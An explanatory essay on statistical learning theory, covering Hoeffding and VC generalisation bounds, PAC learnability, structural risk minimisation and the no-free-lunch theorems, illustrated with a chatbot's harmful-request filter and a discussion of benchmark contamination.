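# Statistical learning theory and the limits of generalisation guarantees

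## What does a generalisation guarantee say?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new ones. It began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s, along with a classification method, the support vector machine. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), its founders were motivated partly by the philosophical question of what allows anyone to draw valid conclusions from data. Its best-known results are generalisation bounds, theorems that limit how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on the data it was learned from.

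Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants a filter that blocks harmful requests. Each input is the text of a request, which human reviewers label "harmful" or "harmless". The filter is a function f that takes a text and returns a label. A loss function assigns a number to each answer. The simplest one, the 0–1 loss, assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one.

The theory treats the stream of requests as draws from a probability distribution D over pairs of text and label. Nobody knows D. The company has only a training sample, which is n labelled requests from that stream. Two averages then matter:

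- The true risk R(f) is the filter's average loss on new examples from D. Under the 0–1 loss it is the probability that the filter mislabels the next request.
- The empirical risk R̂(f) is the filter's average loss on the examples in hand, so here it is just the fraction it gets wrong.

The company can compute the empirical risk but cares about the true risk. The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the empirical risk on the training data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that a filter with a small gap is not necessarily good. A filter that flips a coin is wrong about half the time on any large set of requests, old or new, so it has a small gap but is useless. Even the best possible filter may have a true risk above zero, because reviewers make mistakes and some texts are ambiguous.

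The obvious way to train a filter is empirical risk minimisation, which means picking the function with the lowest empirical risk from some hypothesis class (the set of functions from which the learner chooses). This can lead to severe overfitting, where the filter fits the sample in a way that does not carry over to new cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce learning with a naive spam filter that memorises every e-mail its user has marked as spam. The chatbot company could similarly build a filter that stores every training request with its label and answers "harmless" to any request it has not stored. Its empirical risk is zero, the lowest possible. But if half of all new requests are harmful and none repeats a stored text word for word, its true risk is one half, no better than the coin.

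All of this depends on the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from one distribution, D. The theory assumes nothing else about D, which can have any shape and any amount of label noise. But the i.i.d. assumption is strong. Independence fails if one user sends four hundred rewordings of the same request, since together they carry little more information than one example. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery, where chemists run costly tests on a few hand-picked compounds, so the labelled compounds do not represent the rest. The examples also stop coming from one distribution if users change what they ask once the filter goes live.

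### The form of the guarantee

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define a generalisation bound as a high-probability upper limit on true risk. In the notation above:

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε.

The margin ε shrinks as n grows, and widens as δ, the tolerated chance of failure, gets smaller.

The randomness comes from the sample. For a given filter, the true risk is fixed but unknown, while the empirical risk depends on which requests were sampled. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee applies to the procedure of drawing a sample and computing a bound, which gives a true bound with probability at least 95%. If a thousand companies did this separately, we would expect at most about fifty to get a false bound, and those companies could not tell from their own samples that they had been unlucky.

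A bound of 3.4% limits the share of requests the filter gets wrong across the whole stream, not its chance of error on a particular request. An ordinary filter gives the same text the same answer every time, so if the text has a definite correct label, the filter is either always right on it or always wrong. The errors could all fall on a single topic or language, including a rare one where mistakes do the most damage.

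### A fixed filter on fresh examples

The simplest bound covers a filter that the company finished before it drew the n examples used to check it. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the filter mislabels the i-th example and 0 if it does not. The Zᵢ are independent, each has mean R(f), and their average is R̂(f). So the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from n flips. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives

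P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof is short, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Pick any λ > 0. The average exceeds R(f) by at least ε exactly when exp(λ Σ(Zᵢ − R(f))) is at least exp(λnε), because the exponential function is increasing.
2. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. So the probability in step 1 is at most exp(−λnε) times the mean of exp(λ Σ(Zᵢ − R(f))).
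3. The Zᵢ are independent, so that mean splits into a product of n separate means.
4. Hoeffding's lemma caps each of those means at exp(λ²/8) for any variable that lies between 0 and 1.

Together these give exp(−λnε + nλ²/8). The choice λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible and turns it into exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which accounts for the factor of 2. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

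ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is the square root of ln(40)/20,000, which is about 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. A filter that mislabels 2% of 10,000 fresh requests therefore has a true risk of at most about 3.4%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

This formula does not depend on any property of the filter. It holds equally for ten lines of hand-written rules and for a neural network with a trillion parameters, which is why a fresh test set is so useful. The failure probability also falls very fast as the margin widens. With 10,000 examples, Chebyshev's older inequality gives a chance of at most 2.8% that the estimate is off by three percentage points or more, while Hoeffding's gives at most about 3 in 100 million.

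The formula still gives a wider margin than necessary when errors are rare, because it has to hold for the most variable case, a filter that is wrong half the time. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has a test set of 10,000 images, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that several methods reached error rates below 1% on it in the 1990s. The formula's margin of 1.4 points is larger than those error rates. A calculation that uses the low variance of rare errors gives a margin of roughly 0.2 points either way at a 1% error rate.

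### Choosing a model by looking at the data

The proof needs the filter to be fixed before the examples arrive. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the inequality therefore does not hold for a predictor estimated from the same data, which is the case of most interest. For example, every Zᵢ is zero when the memorising filter is tested on its own training sample, whatever its true risk, so the Zᵢ are no longer independent draws with mean R(f). Applying the formula with n = 10,000 would put the filter's true risk at no more than 1.4%, when it is really 50%.

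*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes each function as having its own set of "bad" datasets, on which its empirical risk is far from its true risk. Hoeffding's inequality shows that each of these sets is small, but doesn't identify the datasets in it. A learner that sees the sample before choosing a function may pick one for which that sample is bad, and could in principle do so for every sample, as the memorising filter does.

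One remedy is for the company to train the filter on one part of its data and test it on another. The filter is then chosen without using the test examples, so the 1.4-point margin applies again. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

The other remedy is to pay for the choice. Suppose the company trains 1,000 filters, scores them all on the same 10,000 test requests, and keeps the best. Each filter has some small chance of a misleading score, and picking the winner favours those that got lucky. The union bound handles this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For k filters fixed before anyone looks at the test set, the chance that any score is off by ε or more is at most 2k exp(−2nε²), so

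ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ).

With k = 1,000 the logarithm rises from 3.69 to 10.6 and the margin from 1.4 to about 2.3 points. The wider margin holds for all 1,000 filters at once, so it holds for the winner however the company picks it. The margin grows slowly because k enters only through a logarithm, and a million filters would need only 3.0 points. For a class with infinitely many functions, however, the margin becomes infinite, so such classes need a different way of counting.

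The guarantee requires the list of filters to be fixed before anyone looks at the test set. In practice, developers look at a score, change something and try again, which can make the guarantee fail. For example, suppose 1,000 worthless filters each assign a label to every possible text by coin flip. On the 10,000 test requests they score around 50%, typically half a point above or below. If a developer reverses the answers of every filter that scored under 50% and lets all 1,000 vote, the combined filter will score about 60% on the test set and 50% on new requests. The error is ten points, though the formula allowed only 2.3, because the combined filter was built using the test scores and so was not on the original list.

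In ordinary practice, reusing a test set seems to do much less damage than the mathematical worst case. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) discusses ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images on which researchers have reported hundreds of results. When other researchers collected a new test set from the same source by the same protocol, the best models still transferred to it fairly well. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over one hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where contestants check their progress against one held-out set for months and a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. It compared the rankings on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

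### When the answers leak

Those studies concern developers who see only scores. They do not cover contamination, in which the test questions and answers end up in the training data. Large language models train on huge amounts of public text, so any public test set is at risk.

A recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem gives the model a bug report or feature request and the project's code, and hidden tests decide whether the model's change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three models from different companies, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered of each problem. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original human-written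 fix or word-for-word details of the problem statement. OpenAI concluded that all three had been trained on at least some of the problems, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI found evidence in its audit that models do better on problems they have seen, but did not establish how many points of any model's score came from memory. It also found a fault that lowers scores. Of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, at least 59.4% had defective tests or descriptions, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but in a later audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

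Contamination damages the guarantee more than ordinary reuse does. Once a model has trained on some of the answers, its score on those problems is partly a training score, and no value of k, the number of candidate models, can correct the formula for this. The developer therefore needs new problems. A fresh set of 500 independent problems would give a margin of about 6.1 points.

*Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an online post about AI safety, asks how far guarantees of this kind could help a machine learn the concepts people care about, including moral ones. The hopeful claim is that if a system behaves as intended in training, and training makes it perform the same way on new cases, then it will behave as intended in use. On that view, work that improves generalisation is also safety work.

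## How do VC bounds turn limited capacity into a guarantee?

The union bound's margin of √(ln(2k/δ)/2n) for k fixed functions applies to training data as well as to a test set. If the company fixes a finite hypothesis class before it collects any examples, it can bound the true risk using the training error, without holding out any data.

The limit rests on uniform convergence, the property that empirical risk is close to true risk for every function in a class at once. This property also justifies empirical risk minimisation. Let f̂ be the function in the class with the lowest empirical risk, and f* the one with the lowest true risk. If every function's empirical risk is within ε of its true risk, then

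R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because f̂ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. So the trained filter is at most 2ε worse than the best filter in the class.

But most useful classes are infinite. Suppose a filter computes nine numbers from each request, such as its length and its count of words on a watch list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and blocks the request if the total exceeds a cut-off. The nine weights and the cut-off are real numbers, so there are infinitely many such filters and the union bound gives an infinite margin. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a quick way to get a finite margin. A computer that stores each of these ten numbers in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴⁰ different filters. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is then about 0.15.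 This estimate is useful, but it depends on how the computer stores numbers. With 128 bits per number, the margin rises to 0.21, though the filters are practically the same.

### Counting labellings instead of functions

The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all the functions as if no two failed together. Hsieh (2019), in *VC Dimension*, points out that for similar functions these failures largely overlap. For example, a simpler filter might give each request a harm score between 0 and 1 and block everything above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.70001 give the same label to nearly every request, so if the sample is misleading about one, it is almost certainly misleading about the other.

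Two Soviet mathematicians worked out how to take account of the overlap. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, counted the different ways in which a class can label a finite set of inputs, and ignored how many functions lie behind each labelling. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of these results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968, three years before they published the proofs. Their approach needs three definitions:

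- The growth function m(n) is the largest number of distinct labellings that the functions in a class can give to any n inputs. With two labels it is at most 2ⁿ.
- A class shatters a set of n inputs if it can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of that set.
- The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If it can shatter sets of any size, d is infinite.

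Thresholds on a line are the easiest case. If n requests are sorted by harm score, their labels depend only on where the threshold falls in that order, so there are n + 1 possible labellings. With 10,000 requests, infinitely many thresholds produce only 10,001 labellings. The class shatters a single request, since a threshold can go on either side of it. It cannot shatter two, because no threshold blocks the lower-scoring request while allowing the higher-scoring one. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

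Now suppose the filter uses two numbers per request, so that each request is a point in a plane and a straight line separates blocked from allowed. These half-planes shatter any three points that do not lie on one line. They cannot shatter four, and there are two cases to check:

- One point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. No line can then separate the inner point from all three outer ones.
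- The four points are the corners of a quadrilateral. Give one label to both ends of one diagonal and the other label to both ends of the other. The diagonals cross, and the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line.

Half-planes therefore have VC dimension 3. They can produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings of any four points. They also can't shatter three points on a line, but the definition requires only one set of three that they can shatter. The same reasoning works in more dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, gives the VC dimension of half-spaces in d dimensions as d + 1, so the nine-number filter has VC dimension 10.

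In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, though the count for the line depends on how its equation is written. Abu-Mostafa describes the VC dimension as the effective number of parameters. But the class of functions that label x positive when sin(θx) is above zero, and negative otherwise, has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter, θ.

The construction relies on binary digits. If θ = 2ᵐπ, the sign of sin(θx) is positive when the m-th binary digit of x is 0 and negative when it is 1, as long as a later digit is not zero. We can therefore choose points whose digits encode every labelling. For two points, take 0.00111 and 0.01011 in binary, which are 7/32 and 11/32. Pairing their first four digits position by position gives (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so setting θ to 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π produces all four labellings. For twenty points, this method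 needs about a million digits and a correspondingly huge θ, which is allowed because θ can be any real number.

The sine family has finite VC dimension on a computer, because a computer stores θ in a finite number of bits. A class of k functions can produce at most k labellings of a set of points, so its VC dimension is at most log₂ k. If θ has 64 bits, the family contains at most 2⁶⁴ functions and shatters at most 64 points.

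### The proof

Replacing k, the number of functions in the finite-class formula, with the number of labellings conveys the idea of the VC bound but does not prove it. Chan (2020), in *Sample and Model Complexity*, makes this substitution first and then states the rigorous bound. The substitution is not a proof because two filters can label every request in the sample identically, and so have the same empirical risk, but label other requests differently and have different true risks. Counting labellings on the sample therefore does not cover both filters.

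Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed the true risk from the problem by comparing two samples:

1. Imagine a second sample of n examples from D, which nobody actually collects. Suppose the first sample is bad, meaning that some function's empirical risk on it is more than ε away from its true risk. For that function the second sample is an ordinary fresh test. By Chebyshev's inequality, its error rate there is within ε/2 of the true risk at least half the time, provided n is at least 2/ε². Whenever this happens, the function's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. So the chance of a bad first sample is at most twice the chance that some function has error rates that far apart. This step is called symmetrisation.
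2. The two samples contain 2n inputs, which the class can label in at most m(2n) ways. Functions that give the same labelling make the same errors on both samples, so one representative of each labelling is enough.
3. All 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, so shuffling them between the two samples changes no probabilities. Fix one labelling, which also fixes which of the 2n examples are errors. Then ask how often a random split into halves gives error rates that differ by ε/2 or more. The answer is at most 2 exp(−ε²n/8). Vapnik and Chervonenkis left out the derivation, which they called "simple but long".
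4. The union bound over at most m(2n) labellings multiplies this by m(2n), and symmetrisation contributes another factor of 2.

The result is

P( some f in the class has |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε ) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−ε²n/8).

This bound is useful only if m grows slowly enough. If the class can produce every labelling, m(2n) is 2²ⁿ, or about exp(1.39n). Since ε is at most 1, the other factor is at least exp(−n/8), so the right-hand side grows with n. The company's memorising filter belongs to such a class, because a lookup table can assign any labels to any set of requests.

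The Sauer–Shelah lemma rules out such growth for any class with a finite VC dimension. It caps the number of labellings at the number of ways to choose at most d of the n inputs:

m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ nᵈ + 1,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. So the growth function equals 2ⁿ up to n = d and is at most a polynomial after that. For half-planes and 100 points, the lemma allows 166,751 labellings out of about 10³⁰.

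Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the slightly stronger result that the number of labellings a class produces on a set is at most the number of subsets of that set the class shatters, counting the empty subset. The proof is by induction on the size of the set, and it starts by removing one input, c. Each labelling of the remaining inputs extends to c in one way or two, so the total number of labellings is the number of labellings of the remaining inputs plus the number of those that extend both ways. By induction, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets without c. For the second, consider only the functions that produce the two-way labellings. If they shatter a subset of the remaining inputs, the class also shatters that subset with c added, because both labels for c are available. By induction again, the second number is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain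 c. Adding the two bounds counts every shattered subset once, which proves the result. If the class has VC dimension d, no shattered subset has more than d members, which gives the lemma.

Several people proved the Sauer–Shelah lemma independently. Norbert Sauer proved it to answer a question from Paul Erdős, while Saharon Shelah, with Micha Perles, needed it for mathematical logic. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, Perles later forgot that he had proved it and proved it again. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version with an exponent one higher than necessary.

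### What the bound gives in numbers

Putting (2n)ᵈ + 1 in place of m(2n), setting the failure probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives an explicit bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (8/n) · ln( 4((2n)ᵈ + 1) / δ ) ).

For the nine-number filter, d = 10. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the logarithm is about 103 and the margin is 0.29. With n = 100,000, the margin is 0.10. A filter that mislabels 5% of 100,000 training requests therefore has a true risk of at most about 15%, no matter how the company chose the weights.

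These guarantees are weak. At this sample size the VC margin is 0.29, while a fresh test set of 10,000 requests gives a margin of 0.014, about twenty times smaller. Even the crude count of 64-bit numbers gives a smaller margin, 0.15, because the VC proof introduces a large constant factor.

In *Learning From Data Lecture 7 Approximation Versus Generalization*, Magdon-Ismail calculates that, for a margin of 0.1 with 90% confidence, the VC bound requires about 30,000 examples when d = 3 and roughly 10,000 more for each further unit of VC dimension. His rule of thumb for practice is ten examples per unit, a thousand times fewer. In *The VC Dimension*, Lin attributes the bound's looseness to worst-case assumptions at every stage of the proof. Hoeffding's inequality allows for any distribution and any target. The growth function uses the worst-case set of inputs, and the polynomial covers the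 richest class with the given d. The union bound allows for any choice the learning algorithm might make.

A company that only wants to certify a finished filter should use a test set. The VC bound is useful earlier, for working out how much data a class of a given capacity needs before low training error is evidence of low error on new data. It also shows that capacity is different from the number of functions or parameters.

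### Which classes can be learned at all?

In 1984, Leslie Valiant gave a formal definition of learning, now known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class is PAC learnable if some learning algorithm, given a finite sample whose size depends only on ε and δ, returns a function with true risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same algorithm and sample size must work for every distribution on which some function in the class makes no errors. The agnostic version drops the assumption of a perfect function and requires a true risk within ε of the lowest in the class.

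Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected this definition to the VC dimension in 1989. The result is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For binary classification with the 0–1 loss and i.i.d. examples, a class is learnable from a finite sample, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This holds for both versions of learnability. Finite VC dimension is also equivalent to uniform convergence and to the success of empirical risk minimisation, so if any algorithm can learn the class in this sense, picking the function with the fewest training errors will also learn it.

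The proof above shows that finite VC dimension is enough. It is also necessary. Suppose a class shatters some set of 2n requests. Let D draw requests from this set uniformly at random, and let a fair coin fix the correct label of each request in advance. Some function in the class is perfect, because the class can produce every labelling. But a learner with n examples has seen at most half of the requests, and their labels give no information about the others. It gets half of the unseen ones wrong on average, so its expected true risk is at least one quarter. There must then be at least one labelling for which the expected risk is this high. Under that labelling, the learner has a true risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The no-free-lunch theorem uses the same argument. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a set exists for every n, so no sample size is large enough to guarantee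 a low true risk.

The same reasoning, made quantitative, shows how many examples a class of VC dimension d requires. Up to constant factors:

- Without a perfect function in the class, the number is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². This is both sufficient and necessary.
- With a perfect function in the class, it lies between (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Reducing ε from 10% to 1% therefore takes a hundred times as much data in the first case and about ten to twenty times as much in the second.

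The threshold filter shows why a perfect function helps so much. If some threshold makes no errors, the learner can place its own anywhere between the highest-scoring harmless example and the lowest-scoring harmful one. Its error can exceed ε only if no example falls in a stretch of scores with probability ε on one side of the true threshold. The chance of that is at most exp(−εn) for each side, so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 369. If the labels are noisy, the learner may have to distinguish a filter with 20% errors from one with 21%. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the error rate of even one fixed filter to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 examples at the same δ.

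*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the quantitative theorem as a relation between VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence. A lower VC dimension leaves room to improve the other three. However, a finite VC dimension does not ensure that the algorithm runs in a reasonable time, which Valiant's definition also required. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that similar results hold for some problems of predicting a number, but that in other settings learning is possible even though uniform convergence fails.

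### Choosing how large a class to use

A class with a small VC dimension gives a small margin, but it may contain no good filter. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the true risk of the trained function into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest true risk of any function in the class, which more data cannot reduce. The estimation error is the extra risk that comes from choosing a function based on a finite sample. It tends to fall with more data and rise with a richer class. A single harm score may be too crude to separate medical questions from requests for poisons, while a filter with thousands of adjustable weights may fit chance patterns in the sample.

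Structural risk minimisation uses the bound itself to make this trade. Before seeing any data, the company lists classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, and gives each a share of the permitted failure probability δ, with the shares adding up to at most δ. The j-th class might get 6δ/(π²j²), since these shares add up to exactly δ over an infinite list. By the union bound, all the margins then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The company picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and margin.

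Suppose that class Hⱼ has VC dimension j, that there are 100,000 examples with δ = 0.05, and that training gives the errors in the second column:

| VC dimension | Lowest training error | Margin | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |
| 10 | 8% | 10.3 points | 18.3% |
| 100 | 5% | 31.4 points | 36.4% |

Of these three classes, the method picks the one with VC dimension 10. The margin would have been 10.1 points if the company had committed to that class from the start, so searching the whole list added only 0.2 points. The list can be infinite, with classes of ever higher VC dimension. The combined class then has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable. The method still gets within ε of any particular function on the list given enough data, but the amount needed depends on how far down the list that function appears.

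The method's weakness is that it depends on the actual size of the margin. Lecture slides from the University of Washington warn that minimising the bound is sensible only if the bound is fairly tight, "which it usually isn't". Lin thinks the bound is similarly loose for all models, which would make it a fair way to compare them. That helps when two classes have the same training error, but it doesn't solve the problem for structural risk minimisation, which adds the margin to the training error. If every margin in the table were ten times too large, the corrected totals would be 20.4%, 9.0% and 8.1%, so the best choice would be the class with VC dimension 100, and the method would have chosen too simple a filter.

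VC bounds are loose partly because the VC dimension does not depend on the data distribution. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave a sharper condition that does. For a given distribution, take the average logarithm of the number of labellings that the class produces on a random sample of size n. Uniform convergence holds for that distribution exactly when this average, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows. If users only sent the same hundred requests, even a class of lookup tables would meet this condition, because it could produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ labellings on a sample of any size.

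Nobody can check that condition without knowing D, but Rademacher complexity replaces it with a quantity that depends on the sample. It measures how well the class can fit random labels. If the two labels are +1 and −1, and coin flips σ₁, …, σₙ replace the true labels of the n training examples, the complexity is the average, over many rounds of coin flips, of the highest value that (1/n) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ) reaches for any f in the class. It is 0 for a single fixed function and 1 for a class that can fit any labels on that sample. *Foundations of Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the resulting bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class has a true risk of at most R̂(f) plus this complexity plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.04. The complexity can be small on a favourable sample even when the VC dimension is large. But computing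 it means repeatedly finding the best fit to random labels, which is typically intractable, and for a class that can fit any labels the bound is as uninformative as the VC bound.

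## Why can no learner do without an inductive bias?

The VC and Rademacher bounds give no information about a class that can fit any labels. Examples alone do not determine what to predict about inputs the learner has not seen, so a better proof would not help. A case with eight possible inputs is small enough to check by hand.

Suppose the chatbot company's filter receives only three yes-or-no facts about each request: whether it contains a word on a watch list, whether it comes from a new account, and whether it is long. There are then 2³ = 8 possible requests and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. Assume that the three facts settle the correct label, and that reviewers have labelled five of the eight requests:

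| Watch-list word | New account | Long | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | harmless |
| no | no | yes | harmless |
| no | yes | no | harmless |
| yes | no | no | harmful |
| yes | no | yes | harmful |
| no | yes | yes | unseen |
| yes | yes | no | unseen |
| yes | yes | yes | unseen |

There are eight ways to label the three unseen requests, and all eight fit the five examples perfectly. Compare three learners:

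- The watch-list learner picks the rule based on a single fact that makes the fewest training errors. It blocks a request exactly when it contains a watch-list word, which is right on all five examples.
- The constant learner ignores the data and always answers "harmless".
- The worst-fit learner searches the same single-fact rules but picks the one with the most training errors. It blocks exactly the requests without a watch-list word, which is wrong on all five examples.

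Write 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and take the unseen requests in the order of the table. The watch-list learner predicts 011, the constant learner 000 and the worst-fit learner 100. Their errors on the three unseen requests depend on which labelling is true:

| True labels | Watch-list learner | Constant learner | Worst-fit learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
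| 010 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 011 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On average, all three learners are wrong on half the unseen requests, and any other learner would be too. Each unseen request is harmful in four of the eight labellings and harmless in the other four, so either prediction is wrong in half of them. The same holds for any other labels on the five seen requests, so the average over all 256 labellings is also one half.

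Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a similar table about bowls of oatmeal. They also consider someone who guesses on three mornings in a row whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the earlier mornings as evidence. There are 128 possible methods of guessing and eight possible histories. Every method is right every time in exactly one history, wrong every time in exactly one other, and right on some mornings and wrong on others in the remaining six.

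The learners tie only on unseen requests. If all eight requests are equally common, the watch-list learner's true risk averages 1.5/8, or 19%. The worst-fit learner's averages 6.5/8, or 81%, because it also gets the five seen requests wrong. Real requests are free text and seldom repeat word for word, so remembering the right answers to old ones helps much less.

### Wolpert's theorem

The general result comes from the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measures learners by their off-training-set error, which is the error on inputs outside the training sample. Let X be a finite set of inputs, and let n be smaller than the number of inputs in X. For a learner A and a true labelling t, let E(A, t) be the expected off-training-set error of A after n examples. With two labels and the 0–1 loss, every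 learner satisfies

(1 / 2^|X|) · Σₜ E(A, t) = 1/2,

where |X| is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all 2^|X| labellings.

The factor in front of the sum gives every labelling the same weight, which is the theorem's main assumption. This is equivalent to choosing each input's label by a separate toss of a fair coin, so the labels in the sample carry no information about the labels outside it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version for noisy labels, which averages uniformly over all the probability distributions that could connect inputs to labels.

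Wolpert also compares learners in pairs. Loosely speaking, for any two learners, each has the lower off-training-set error on the same number of labellings. In the toy case, the watch-list learner beats the constant learner on two labellings, loses on two and ties on four. Wolpert's best-known example compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. In both, a researcher scores several learning methods on parts of the data held back from them. The researcher then chooses the method with the lowest error in cross-validation, and the one with the highest error in anti-cross-validation. On average over all labellings, the two do equally well.

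The tie depends on the loss function. Wolpert notes in a working paper that under squared loss, for example, some learners are better than others in advance. Suppose a filter may answer with any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the square of the distance from the true label. If a coin decides the label, an answer of 0 or 1 has an average loss of 0.5, while an answer of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.25. But a learner can gain this advantage by hedging, even if it ignores the data.

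Few people believe that coin tosses decide the labels of real requests, and Wolpert does not ask them to. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. The more general result is a formula for how well a learner does when some labellings are likelier than others. If a learner has seen data d and chosen the function h, its expected off-training-set error is

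Σₜ P(t | d) · err(h, t),

where P(t | d) is the probability of the labelling t given the data, and err(h, t) is the share of unseen inputs on which h and t disagree. The first factor depends only on the world and the second only on the learner's choice. The learner does well if it puts its low errors where the probability is high, which Wolpert describes as being "aligned" with the world.

For example, suppose the labelling 011 has probability one half and the other seven share the rest equally. The expected error is then 29% for the watch-list learner, 57% for the constant learner and 71% for the worst-fit learner. If 100 has probability one half instead, the watch-list learner's expected error is 71% and the worst-fit learner's is 29%. To justify a learner, one must therefore claim that the world departs from uniformity in a direction that suits that learner, not just that the world is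 far from uniform. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can justify such a claim and, if nobody can, whether all learning algorithms are equally unjustified.

### One bad problem for every learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook has a no-free-lunch theorem that does not give weights to problems. Take any learner for two labels and the 0–1 loss, and any sample size n smaller than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution D for which

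- some function has a true risk of zero, and
- with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the sample, the learner's true risk is at least 1/8.

The proof starts from the coin-toss argument that showed why finite VC dimension is necessary for learning. With 2n equally likely inputs, the learner's true risk averages at least 1/4 over all labellings, because a sample of n examples misses at least half of the inputs. At least one labelling therefore has an expected risk of at least 1/4, though the function that gives those labels has zero risk.

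Sutherland (2023), in *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*, derives the probability in the theorem from this expected risk. Let p be the probability, over samples, that the learner's risk is at least 1/8. The risk is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 otherwise, so the expected risk is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected risk is at least 1/4, p ≥ 1/7.

Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has formalised the textbook's theorem.

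The constants 1/8 and 1/7 are not important. Random samples usually contain repeats, so for large n a sample leaves out about 61% of the 2n inputs, and the average risk over all labellings is closer to 0.30 than 0.25. If the proof uses 100n inputs instead of 2n, the sample leaves out at least 99% of them and the average risk is at least 0.495. There are far more possible requests than any company could label, so the worst case for a filter is about as bad as guessing.

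Wolpert's theorem is that all learners perform equally well when averaged over problems. The textbook theorem is that for each learner there is some problem on which it does badly. Its proof averages over labellings, but the theorem doesn't assume that all labellings are equally likely. It also counts errors on seen inputs, as true risk normally does. It doesn't imply that all learners perform equally well, because it allows one learner to beat another on almost every problem that anyone will ever meet.

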